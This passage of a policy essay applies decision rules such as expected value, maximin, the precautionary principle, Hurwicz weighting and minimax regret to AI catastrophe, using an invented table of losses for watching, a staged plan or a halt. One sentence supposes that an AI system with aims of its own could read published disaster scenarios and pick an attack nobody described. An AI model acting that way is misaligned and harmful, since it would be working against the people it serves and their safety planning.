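The record concerns the first factor, the chance that dangerous systems arrive. A superforecaster could reach 0.38 percent by giving such systems a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 0.76 percent chance if they do. Raising the first number to 100 percent would only double the total to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the AI experts' median. Most of a gap like that comes from the second factor, which no benchmark tests. Faster progress could raise the second factor too, by leaving less time for safety work, but the size of that effect is also a guess.

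Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. They were less wrong about AI's effects on the world than about its capabilities, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe means forecasting those effects.

The record weakens one argument for low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who took the tournament seriously should trust its forecasting specialists over its AI experts, since domain experts usually forecast worse. On AI progress, the AI experts have since forecast better than the specialists.

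AI may itself provide better forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known how quickly their accuracy falls on less ordinary ones. The paper lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, among the open problems. Planners need such forecasts to judge how much a measure would lower the risk.

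### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give these probabilities no weight. They say a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past case resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low figure, and that the figure would describe today's technology. The second way is to reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions for which nobody has such a theory. The third way is to rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and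 Kapoor found that the tournament's participants were speculating much as anyone else would.

A good track record would justify trusting someone's judgment without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't be used to identify who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except when it is below 1 percent, in which case they report 1 percent. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores higher.

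Those numbers overstate the difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different sets of events, so chance differences between the sets outweigh the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts are enough, or about 1,000 if all of those events have true probabilities below 1 percent. A patient organiser could run that smaller test. But it would not show whether someone who judges the probability of rare floods and bank failures well can also judge the probability of extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is hard to answer on that point.

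They also argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

The usual reply is that a government can refuse to state a probability but can't avoid acting on one. In the table of three options, a government that watches instead of adopting the staged plan behaves as if the probability of catastrophe were below about 0.26 percent. But a probability worked out from someone's choices need not rest on any evidence, as Sunstein argues with the example of the Labradors, and some decision rules use no probabilities at all. The reply has more force against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they make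 judgments about the risk themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can know that if the risk can't be estimated. They also say that a 15 percent risk is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies an optimistic figure of about 0.015 percent.

Their demand for justification is strongest against measures that are expensive or restrict people. It is weak against cheaper measures such as an offline backup or an emergency drill, which are the kind they prefer.

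Another reader of the essay noticed that forecasts of AI catastrophe already include guesses about how companies and governments will respond, which would be a problem even if the forecasts were perfect. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. Someone may give a low probability of AI catastrophe because they expect good precautions, so a planner would be wrong to treat that figure as a reason to skip them. The columns of the decision table describe the danger before the planner acts, so survey answers do not fit into the table directly.

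### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

The expected value rule can also go wrong when losses have no upper limit. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the dismal theorem.

Losses hurt more as people get poorer. In a formula economists often use, each halving of income does twice as much harm as the one before, so the harm grows without limit as income approaches zero.

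Planners also have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary, and the true spread could be much wider than it looks. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve.

The planner then multiplies harm by probability. Suppose the probability of a disaster falls with the fourth power of the number of times it halves income. A disaster that halves income 20 times is then 16 times less likely than one that halves it 10 times, but about 1,000 times worse. For larger disasters, harm continues to grow faster than probability falls, so the expected harm is infinite. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of one halving, the probability would fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ between 10 and 20 halvings, and the extreme cases would add very little to the expected harm.

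Taken literally, Weitzman's theorem puts no limit on what people today should give up to secure a little more income for the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He capped the worst loss at a level related to the value of a statistical life, and observed that how much people should give up then depends heavily on the cap. He mentioned runaway computer systems among other dangers that might raise the same problem.

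The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and the formula used makes harm grow without limit as consumption nears zero. He also thought the formula implausible, because it implies that society should pay trillions of dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and nobody behaves that way.

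Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds: with a fat tail, the result depends mostly on the extremes, where evidence is thinnest, and on where the analyst cuts them off. In the decision table, the cutoff is $5 trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. One way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 to ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*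 (2019), defends a much lower cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. British risk assessors exclude emerging risks rarer than once in 100,000 years.

Any cutoff for ignoring small risks causes problems when those risks add up. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every day has a 63 percent chance of dying from it within 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a deeper problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life and can exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. Each later exchange offers ten times as many years at 99.9 percent of the previous probability. Each exchange looks sensible, but after 20,000 of them the person has about one chance in 500 million of getting any extra years. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse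 a far better prize because of a tiny extra risk, which also seems wrong. Some philosophers instead accept that every exchange is worth making. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a modest good for certain.

This dispute matters less for AI than the comparison with Pascal suggests. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is 38 times Buffon's limit, and most published estimates are higher. Tiny probabilities arise when someone estimates the effect of a single measure. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it had a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, but Buffon's rule would exclude it at those odds. A government buys many measures, and if it applied the rule to each one separately, it could reject a whole programme that would probably be worth having.

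### Break-even analysis

A planner who can't defend an exact probability may still be able to say whether it is above or below a threshold. Sunstein recommends this approach for regulators. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it without needing a more exact estimate. But if a technology's benefits and harms could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, with no probabilities for either, the regulator can't use this method to decide.

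The decision table sets the threshold between watching and the staged plan at a 0.26 percent probability of catastrophe, assuming that serious incidents are ten times as likely as catastrophes. The threshold rises to 0.45 percent if serious incidents never happen and falls to 0.05 percent if they are a hundred times as likely. The threshold for the halt is about 77 percent in all three cases. An official who puts the probability at 1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent would therefore both choose the staged plan.

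The tournament gives a rough idea of forecasters' views, because it also asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent, or a little under 0.3 percent per decade if spread evenly. That is just above the threshold for a staged plan covering a decade. Most people would think a $5 trillion disaster much more likely than one that kills 800 million people, so even this sceptical group would probably put its chance well above the threshold. However, the costs in the table are invented, and a real planner would need to replace them with actual figures.

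The 77 percent figure is much less secure, because it depends on the $5 trillion cap. Suppose "catastrophe" instead means that everyone dies, and the planner values 340 million American lives at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion in total. If the halt still reduces the loss by a fifth compared with the staged plan, as in the table, it breaks even at a catastrophe probability of about 0.3 percent. If it reduces the loss by only a thousandth, it breaks even at about 37 percent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, the halt doesn't break even at any probability. For anyone who includes extinction, the case for a halt therefore depends largely on whether it would work.

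### Scenario writers and insurers

Break-even analysis needs a list of disasters and a loss for each one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build that list. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Events can move from unimagined to imagined, and from either to observed, but the model assumes that none are forgotten. Writing scenarios moves events from the unimagined class to the imagined one before they happen.

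The method comes from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury collects data from insurers under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In 2024 it required them to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers in a hypothetical attack, in which a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The Treasury specified the explosive, the wind and the area of contamination.

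For AI, one team would write a scenario in similar detail, such as a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Underwriters, the people at an insurer who assess risks, would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The organiser would multiply the two, add the result to the running total, publish it and commission another scenario. An analyst who skips this work and notices only a share π of the imagined risk will underestimate the expected yearly loss by

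(1 − π) × yearly frequency × average loss.

If a disaster that costs $100 billion happens once every 200 years on average, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who accounts for only 40 percent of that loss underestimates it by $300 million a year. Scenarios also help with prevention, since each describes a chain of events and planners can look for the link that is easiest to break.

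Carpenter and colleagues separate the scenario writers from the underwriters who estimate frequencies, because a team that has spent weeks making a disaster vivid is likely to overrate its probability. Underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario can treat it sceptically and, where they see reason to, give it a frequency close to zero. In the model, this process improves on casual guesswork if the underwriters' errors shrink as the scenarios become more extreme, which is an untested assumption. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the exercise can produce a false alarm that an analyst who never read the scenario would have avoided.

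The terrorism exercise also leaves out the hardest part, which is estimating how likely an attack is. The Treasury mainly asks insurers how much a given attack would cost them. Underwriters estimating the frequency of an AI catastrophe would face the same lack of past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their estimates would probably be most useful for limited disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, where insurers know what the damage costs and have some experience of attackers. The model also assumes that the average loss per event is finite, which excludes Weitzman's problem. Carpenter and colleagues warn against assigning an infinite loss to one imagined event, since it would then outweigh any benefit AI could have.

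In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) has since called on the federal government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks. Publishing the scenarios would let other planners use them, but it could also give attackers ideas. An AI system with aims of its own might read them and choose an attack that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

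## When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case alone?

A planner who trusts none of these probabilities can use the worst-case rule, which doesn't require them. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest, which in the decision table is halting frontier AI. The $2 trillion that the halt costs if no disaster comes does not affect the choice.

Planning for the worst case alone would be absurd as a general rule. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a regulator considering a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. There is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger, which could harm millions of patients. The regulator would have to reject the drug under the worst-case rule. Careful defenders therefore recommend the rule only in special circumstances,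 and the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what those are.

### Rawls's three conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would look first at how the worst-off fare, since anyone might turn out to be one of them. He did not think people should make most decisions this way. In the passages that Sunstein quotes, Rawls calls the rule "unusual" and says that three features of a situation make it plausible:

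1. The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The person cares very little, if at all, about anything they might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Suppose a farmer has enough food for the winter, and a stranger offers to bet twice as much food against all of it. The farmer can't work out the chance of winning. The family couldn't eat the extra food and would starve if they lost what they had, so the farmer should refuse. If they were already short of food, or could buy more in the next village, the answer would be less obvious. Rawls thought the case for the rule was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

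The social theorist Jon Elster made a related argument about nuclear power in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). If the options share the same best outcome and nobody knows the odds, he argued, a rational planner should choose as though the worst were certain, because doing so does not lower the best possible outcome.

Watching and the staged plan come close to meeting Elster's condition. Watching loses $1 billion at best and $5 trillion at worst, while the staged plan loses $10 billion at best and $3 trillion at worst. Moving from watching to the staged plan therefore costs at most $9 billion more and may save $2 trillion. By contrast, moving from the staged plan to the halt costs $1.99 trillion more if no disaster comes and saves only $600 billion in a catastrophe.

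Elster's own example shows how easily a planner can rely on probabilities while trying to plan without them. He wrote that the doubts about sun, wind and water power were too great for these sources to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein, who thinks the example has aged badly, asks what implicit probability lay behind that judgment. A planner may make such a judgment while drawing up the list of options, before applying any rule to it.

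### Rebuilding the precautionary principle

Worst-case reasoning entered public policy mainly through the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before scientists have settled how real they are. The principle has more than 20 definitions. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) presents three of them in order of strictness and asks what they would mean for AI.

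The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The strong version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, came from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. It doesn't mention cost, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity. A super-strong version forbids the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. No developer of a new AI system could meet this standard, which Kaivanto notes is stricter than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in American criminal trials.

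Some opponents of precaution go just as far in the other direction. Kaivanto cites a 2019 publication in which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, urged policymakers to reject the precautionary principle for AI and not let speculative concerns hold back concrete benefits.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looks for a defensible middle version of the precautionary principle. He begins with a choice between one option that leads to either $100 or being shot, and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, the first option might be better. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Rawls's three conditions explain this choice, since the odds are unknown, another $50 matters little, and being shot matters enormously. Gardiner proposes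 that governments should take precautions against the worst case whenever all three conditions hold.

Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions for planning for the worst case alone. He argued that the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disputes that the cost would be manageable. He argues that countries that really followed the worst-case rule would immediately spend enormous sums, and that higher energy prices would probably cause unemployment and poverty too serious to count as a small loss. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project altogether, arguing that several different practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single principle does.

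Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, since otherwise any imagined horror would justify precautions. Phillips-Robins objects that officials can't say what is realistic without using probabilities. They might accept a 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Once they have numbers like these, they might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

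Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, defends precaution against credible threats whose probabilities are not well founded. For example, a climate model might put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050 at 18 percent, but the model itself could be inadequate. Officials would then have good reason to take the collapse seriously and little reason to trust the 18 percent. Hopster would have them first check whether a threat is credible. Fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks fail this test, however terrible the imagined harm. For threats that pass, the worse the harm would be, the less evidence officials should need before they act. Where the probabilities are well founded, Hopster prefers cost-benefit analysis.

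Hopster's position seems workable, because ruling out absurd scenarios takes less knowledge than assigning probabilities to the rest. Someone who has only heard a stranger's voice on the telephone, for example, can rule out a height of four metres without being able to guess the stranger's actual height.

AI catastrophe probably passes the test of realism, given how AI researchers and forecasters answered the surveys. But those same answers put in doubt Rawls's first condition, that the probabilities can't be reliably known. A planner who applies the worst-case rule has to accept the answers as a sign that informed people take the danger seriously, yet not trust the percentages, and it is hard to do both consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty because they think the percentages deserve no weight. However, they oppose restrictions on AI development, and their argument, if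 it is right, establishes the first of the three conditions for imposing them. To reject the worst-case rule, they have to argue that one of the other two conditions isn't met.

### Objections and replies

One complaint about the rule, in Rawls's and Gardiner's form, is that it is trivial. Sunstein says that people who can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1 might as well do so, and need no theory to decide that. Some writers avoid triviality by dropping Rawls's second condition and applying the rule even where protection is expensive, but that makes the rule much harder to defend. A better reply is that officials do not always treat easy cases as easy. They may argue for years about how likely an attack is when a cheap backup would let them survive it, and the rule gives them a reason to stop arguing and buy the backup.

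Economists, including John Harsanyi in 1975, made the more damaging objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the rule. In Sunstein's illustration, one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60 percent chance of something very bad and a 40 percent chance of something just short of terrible. Someone following the rule would choose the second option because its worst case is slightly better.

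The decision table can be used to estimate how averse to large losses a planner would have to be to prefer the halt. This estimate uses the higher of the two earlier sets of probabilities, 10 percent for a serious incident and 1 percent for a catastrophe, and assumes that harm rises as some power of the loss. The halt then beats the staged plan only if doubling a loss makes it about 3,000 times as bad, and few people feel that way about any loss short of ruin.

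Sunstein replies that Harsanyi's charge assumes odds that the planner, by hypothesis, does not have. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two attitudes that the dispute confuses. Someone may be pessimistic because they can't assign sharp probabilities, or may give extra attention to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Harsanyi's charge succeeds against an extreme form of the second attitude, but Rawls's defenders can rely on the first. Sunstein concedes that the charge holds when officials know, for example, that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. Avoiding the worst case whatever the sacrifice would then be excessive anywhere in that range.

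Others deny that a planner is ever without probabilities. Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept for practical policymaking and uses a Dutch book argument to support Friedman's view that choices reveal probabilities. Suppose someone sells two tickets. One costs $30 and pays $100 if there is an AI disaster. The other costs $60 and pays $100 if there isn't. A buyer who takes both pays $90 and collects $100 whatever happens, so the seller is certain to lose $10. The seller can rule out such losses only by setting prices that behave like probabilities, which here means that they add up to $100.

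The seller could also refuse to trade. Phillips-Robins answers that a government cannot refuse, since doing nothing about AI is also a bet. But the government's bet may reveal very little about how likely it thinks catastrophe is. Adopting the staged plan in the table shows only that it acts as if the probability were between about 0.3 and 77 percent.

Even if Knightian uncertainty exists, it may be too rare to matter much. Sunstein says regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, though he adds that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them". For the more common case, where a range is available, decision theorists have a milder rule called gamma-maximin. The planner works out each option's expected loss under the least favourable probabilities in the range and chooses the option with the lowest figure. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart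 2025) lists gamma-maximin among the conservative rules related to precaution.

A little knowledge about the odds is enough to change which plan is best. Suppose the planner believes only that a catastrophe has a probability between 1 and 5 percent, with serious incidents ten times as likely. At the unfavourable end of that range, the expected losses are about 350 for watching, 185 for the staged plan and 2,030 for the halt, so the planner should still choose the staged plan. The halt becomes the best choice only if the range extends above about 77 percent. A planner who knows nothing about the odds must extend the range to 100 percent, which makes the milder rule the same as the worst-case rule.

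### Why the size of gains and losses matters

A planner without probabilities may still know how much is at stake. Sunstein compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. The worst-case rule selects the first because its worst outcome is better by 1, even though its best outcome is worse by 5. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor annoyance, but the rule looks much better if it is the difference between life and death.

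In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring at best $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst a net loss of $10 million, compared with a ban. The worst-case rule requires the ban, but few people would give up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid losing $10 million. Sunstein concludes that regulators can do a rough cost-benefit analysis of the rule itself by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by avoiding it.

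Planners also have to ask what else the money could do. Sunstein imagines a society that faces a number of possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of extremely bad but not catastrophic hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it pays whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the very likely hazards. For example, a health ministry that spent its whole budget guarding against AI-designed pathogens would have no money for an ordinary flu season.

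In the abstract of *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but named four situations where it might still be attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its low probability, so expected value already favours removing it and no special rule is needed. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein's later essay is more favourable to precaution than this suggests. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among the examples.

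### Could a halt on AI meet the conditions?

With the table's figures, a halt fails Rawls's second condition. It guarantees that losses will not exceed 2,400, but a planner who gives up that guarantee for the staged plan may lose only 10, and nobody could claim to care very little about a difference of more than $2 trillion. Sunstein likewise argues that, for AI in general, removing the worst cases would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The third condition is doubtful too, since a loss of 3,000 is not obviously intolerable to someone prepared to accept 2,400.

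Those who favour a halt usually have extinction in mind, and the $2 trillion that a halt costs is less than a thousandth of the $3,400 trillion value of all American lives. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, distinguishes irreversible ruin from everyday dangers such as crossing a road, where people know the worst that can happen to them. Supporters of a halt can add that it only delays most of AI's benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a strong answer, although some patients would die before a delayed cure arrived.

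The answer works only if the halt removes the possibility of extinction. If a secret project could still end in extinction, watching, the staged plan and the halt all have the same worst case, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over another. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it would not favor even a halt that made extinction a hundred times less likely. Phillips-Robins sees the same difficulty in pandemic policy, where many measures reduce the danger but none eliminates it. Supporters have a good argument that the halt would improve the odds, but that argument relies on probabilities.

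A halt may also end in catastrophe. If one country stops and a reckless rival takes the lead, the first country could lose the benefits of AI and still suffer the disaster. Its loss would then be 7,000, made up of 2,000 in forgone benefits and the 5,000 that a catastrophe costs under "watch only", and the halt would have the worst outcome of all the options. Delayed medicine could also reverse the choice. The halt's worst case is only 600 better than the staged plan's, and 60,000 extra deaths from delayed cures, valued at $10 million each, would cancel that advantage.

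Phillips-Robins thinks this problem leaves the precautionary principle unable to guide decisions. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, so a rule of avoiding catastrophe gives officials reason both to allow the work and to stop it.

Supporters of a halt can reply by proposing one that binds every country able to build frontier systems, so that no rival can take the lead. This depends on how likely the agreement is to hold. They can also say that a rival's uncontrolled system would be no worse for the world than a domestic one, and that racing would only bring the danger closer. But that makes the worst cases equal, so the rule again gives no answer. Or they can follow the Wingspread Statement and require developers to prove their systems safe. That can't settle the matter if the halt could itself cause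 a catastrophe, since the halt's supporters would then have to prove it safe too. Hopster adopts a more useful standard from the philosopher Daniel Steel, that the cure must not be worse than the disease. An enforceable international halt that left existing AI systems in use might meet that standard if extinction is a realistic threat, but a halt by one country alone has a much weaker claim.

Kaivanto proposes a middle course, in which a regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking an AI system with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the system when the ratio of the first to the second is small enough and approve it when the ratio is large enough. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, for example by allowing a trial of limited size and length. This middle range exists only if scientists can tell harmful systems from harmless ones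 to some degree. If the public has no trust in the science, it sees no middle range, and people split into those who want a ban and those who oppose one.

### Weighing the worst against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951. The planner chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 to express caution, and gives each option the score

w × worst loss + (1 − w) × best loss.

The planner chooses the option with the lowest score. If w is 1, this is the worst-case rule, and if w is 0, it is maximax, under which the planner considers only the best possible outcome.

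| Option | Score | Weight 50% | Weight 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Watch only | 1 + 4,999w | 2,501 | 4,500 |
| Staged plan | 10 + 2,990w | 1,505 | 2,701 |
| Halt | 2,000 + 400w | 2,200 | 2,360 |

The halt is better than the staged plan when 2,590w is greater than 1,990, so w, the weight on the worst case, must be above about 77 percent. Watching is best only when w is below about 0.45 percent, and the staged plan is best between those two values. In Sunstein's example with −5 and −6, the cautious option is better only when the weight is above 83 percent. Banning the $2 billion technology is better only when it is above 99.5 percent.

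The 77 percent equals the halt's break-even probability because every option in the table does best with no disaster and worst in a catastrophe. The weight therefore enters the sum exactly as a probability of catastrophe would if serious incidents never happened. But the weight describes how cautious the planner is, not how dangerous AI is. Two officials with the same evidence could choose weights of 40 and 90 percent, and no further evidence about AI would show which of them was right.

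Hurwicz's formula also ignores everything between the extremes. If the loss from watching during a serious incident rose from 200 to 4,900, the score for watching would stay the same. A planner could avoid that by treating all the futures as equally likely, which is called the principle of insufficient reason. The average losses would then be 1,734 for watching, 1,023 for the staged plan and 2,140 for the halt. Sunstein calls this principle arbitrary, because having no reason to think one future more likely than another is not a reason to think them equally likely. The averages also change if the planner splits "no disaster" into two columns.

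People seem to prefer another compromise. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, published in 1992, in which participants chose principles for distributing goods. Most preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum to either the highest average alone or Rawls's priority for the worst-off. A planner could apply this to AI by excluding any option that might lose more than some limit and choosing among the rest by expected value. Only the halt qualifies under a limit of $2.5 trillion, but a limit of $3 trillion also allows the staged plan, which has the lower expected loss at most published probabilities. The planner would then have to defend the limit, which voters could at least understand and debate.

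### What American agencies have to do

Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets out how US agencies should do cost-benefit analysis. The version now in force dates from September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still describes the 2023 version as rescinded.

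The duty to do the analysis remains. In November 2026, two writers at the Tax Law Center were asking the White House to exempt tax and transfer rules from it (Speck, 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

The 2003 text does not tell agencies to plan for the worst case. If uncertainty comes from a lack of data, it suggests they consider postponing the decision until they have done more research, but warns that both delay and research have costs. If the science is too uncertain to assign probabilities, agencies may present several plausible scenarios without them. If they can't quantify important benefits or costs, they should do a break-even analysis. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the guidance on catastrophes of unknown probability vague, and possibly out of date even when it was new.

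An agency that wanted to restrict a dangerous AI system could work within these instructions. It could describe the catastrophe as a scenario, say how likely it would have to be for the rule's benefits to exceed its costs, and explain why waiting for better data would be risky. Phillips-Robins wanted to go further and amend the circular so that agencies facing extreme risks would estimate costs and benefits in numbers wherever possible and also make a detailed case in words. His reason was that a calculation based on a tiny probability of an enormous loss is easy to get wrong. The circular applies only to formal rules, and much of what the government does about catastrophic risks, such as setting conditions for funding research on dangerous pathogens, involves no formal rule.

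## Does minimising regret give better advice?

Minimax regret, Savage's rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, also needs no probabilities. Under it, unlike under the worst-case rule, a needless halt counts as a mistake. With L(a, s) again standing for the loss from option a in future s, the regret is

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option has in future s.

In the decision table, the smallest losses are 1 with no disaster, 60 in a serious incident and 2,400 in a catastrophe. Subtracting each of these from the losses in its column gives the regrets, again in billions of dollars.

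| Option | No disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Watch only | 0 | 140 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Staged plan | 9 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Halt | 1,999 | 1,960 | 0 | 1,999 |

The staged plan minimises regret because at worst it costs $600 billion more than the best option, whereas a needless halt wastes almost $2 trillion.

### Counting missed benefits

Under the worst-case rule, only the catastrophe column of the table matters. Suppose the halt lost 2,999 there, $1 billion less than the staged plan. The planner would still have to halt, giving up $2 trillion of benefits to save that $1 billion. Minimising regret would instead favour the staged plan, which seems much more sensible, because its largest regret would be 9, compared with 1,999 for the halt.

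A planner who uses regret can also ignore any cost or damage that no option affects. Anderson and Zachary give the example of deciding how much electricity generation Britain should build in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it has. Under the worst-case rule, a poor estimate of that bill could determine which future counts as the worst. Regret compares options within the same future, so the bill cancels out. An AI planner could likewise leave out any damage that none of the available measures would prevent.

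Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random tables with three options, two equally likely futures and losses between 0 and 1. The average loss was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the futures were equally likely and minimised the expected loss would have lost 0.325 on average, so minimax regret came close without using the probabilities. In a real decision about AI, though, one loss may be thousands of times larger than the others, and minimax regret may not do as well.

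### When more data cannot settle the odds

Manski recommends minimising regret for problems that more data of the same kind would not solve. Suppose a fifth of the patients in a drug trial drop out, and 60 percent of the rest recover. The true recovery rate is 48 percent if none of the missing patients recovered and 68 percent if all of them did. A trial ten times as large, with the same dropout rate, would leave the same gap. Researchers can get a single figure by assuming that the missing patients did as well as the others, but stronger assumptions make the result less credible. Manski would report the range and choose a treatment without claiming a more precise figure.

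Suppose treatment A helps between 50 and 60 percent of patients and treatment B helps between 30 and 90 percent. Under the worst-case rule, doctors should use A, because it helps at least 50 percent of patients and B might help only 30 percent. But A could help as many as 40 fewer patients in every 100 than B would have, while B could help at most 30 fewer than A. Under minimax regret, doctors should therefore use B, because its largest possible shortfall is smaller.

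They can do better still by splitting the patients. If 57 percent get B and the rest get A, the largest regret falls to about 17 patients in every 100, whichever treatment turns out to be worse. Manski calls this diversification. A government could do something similar by funding several kinds of AI defence at once, but it could not safely test a dangerous AI system on half the population, because the damage might not stay within that half.

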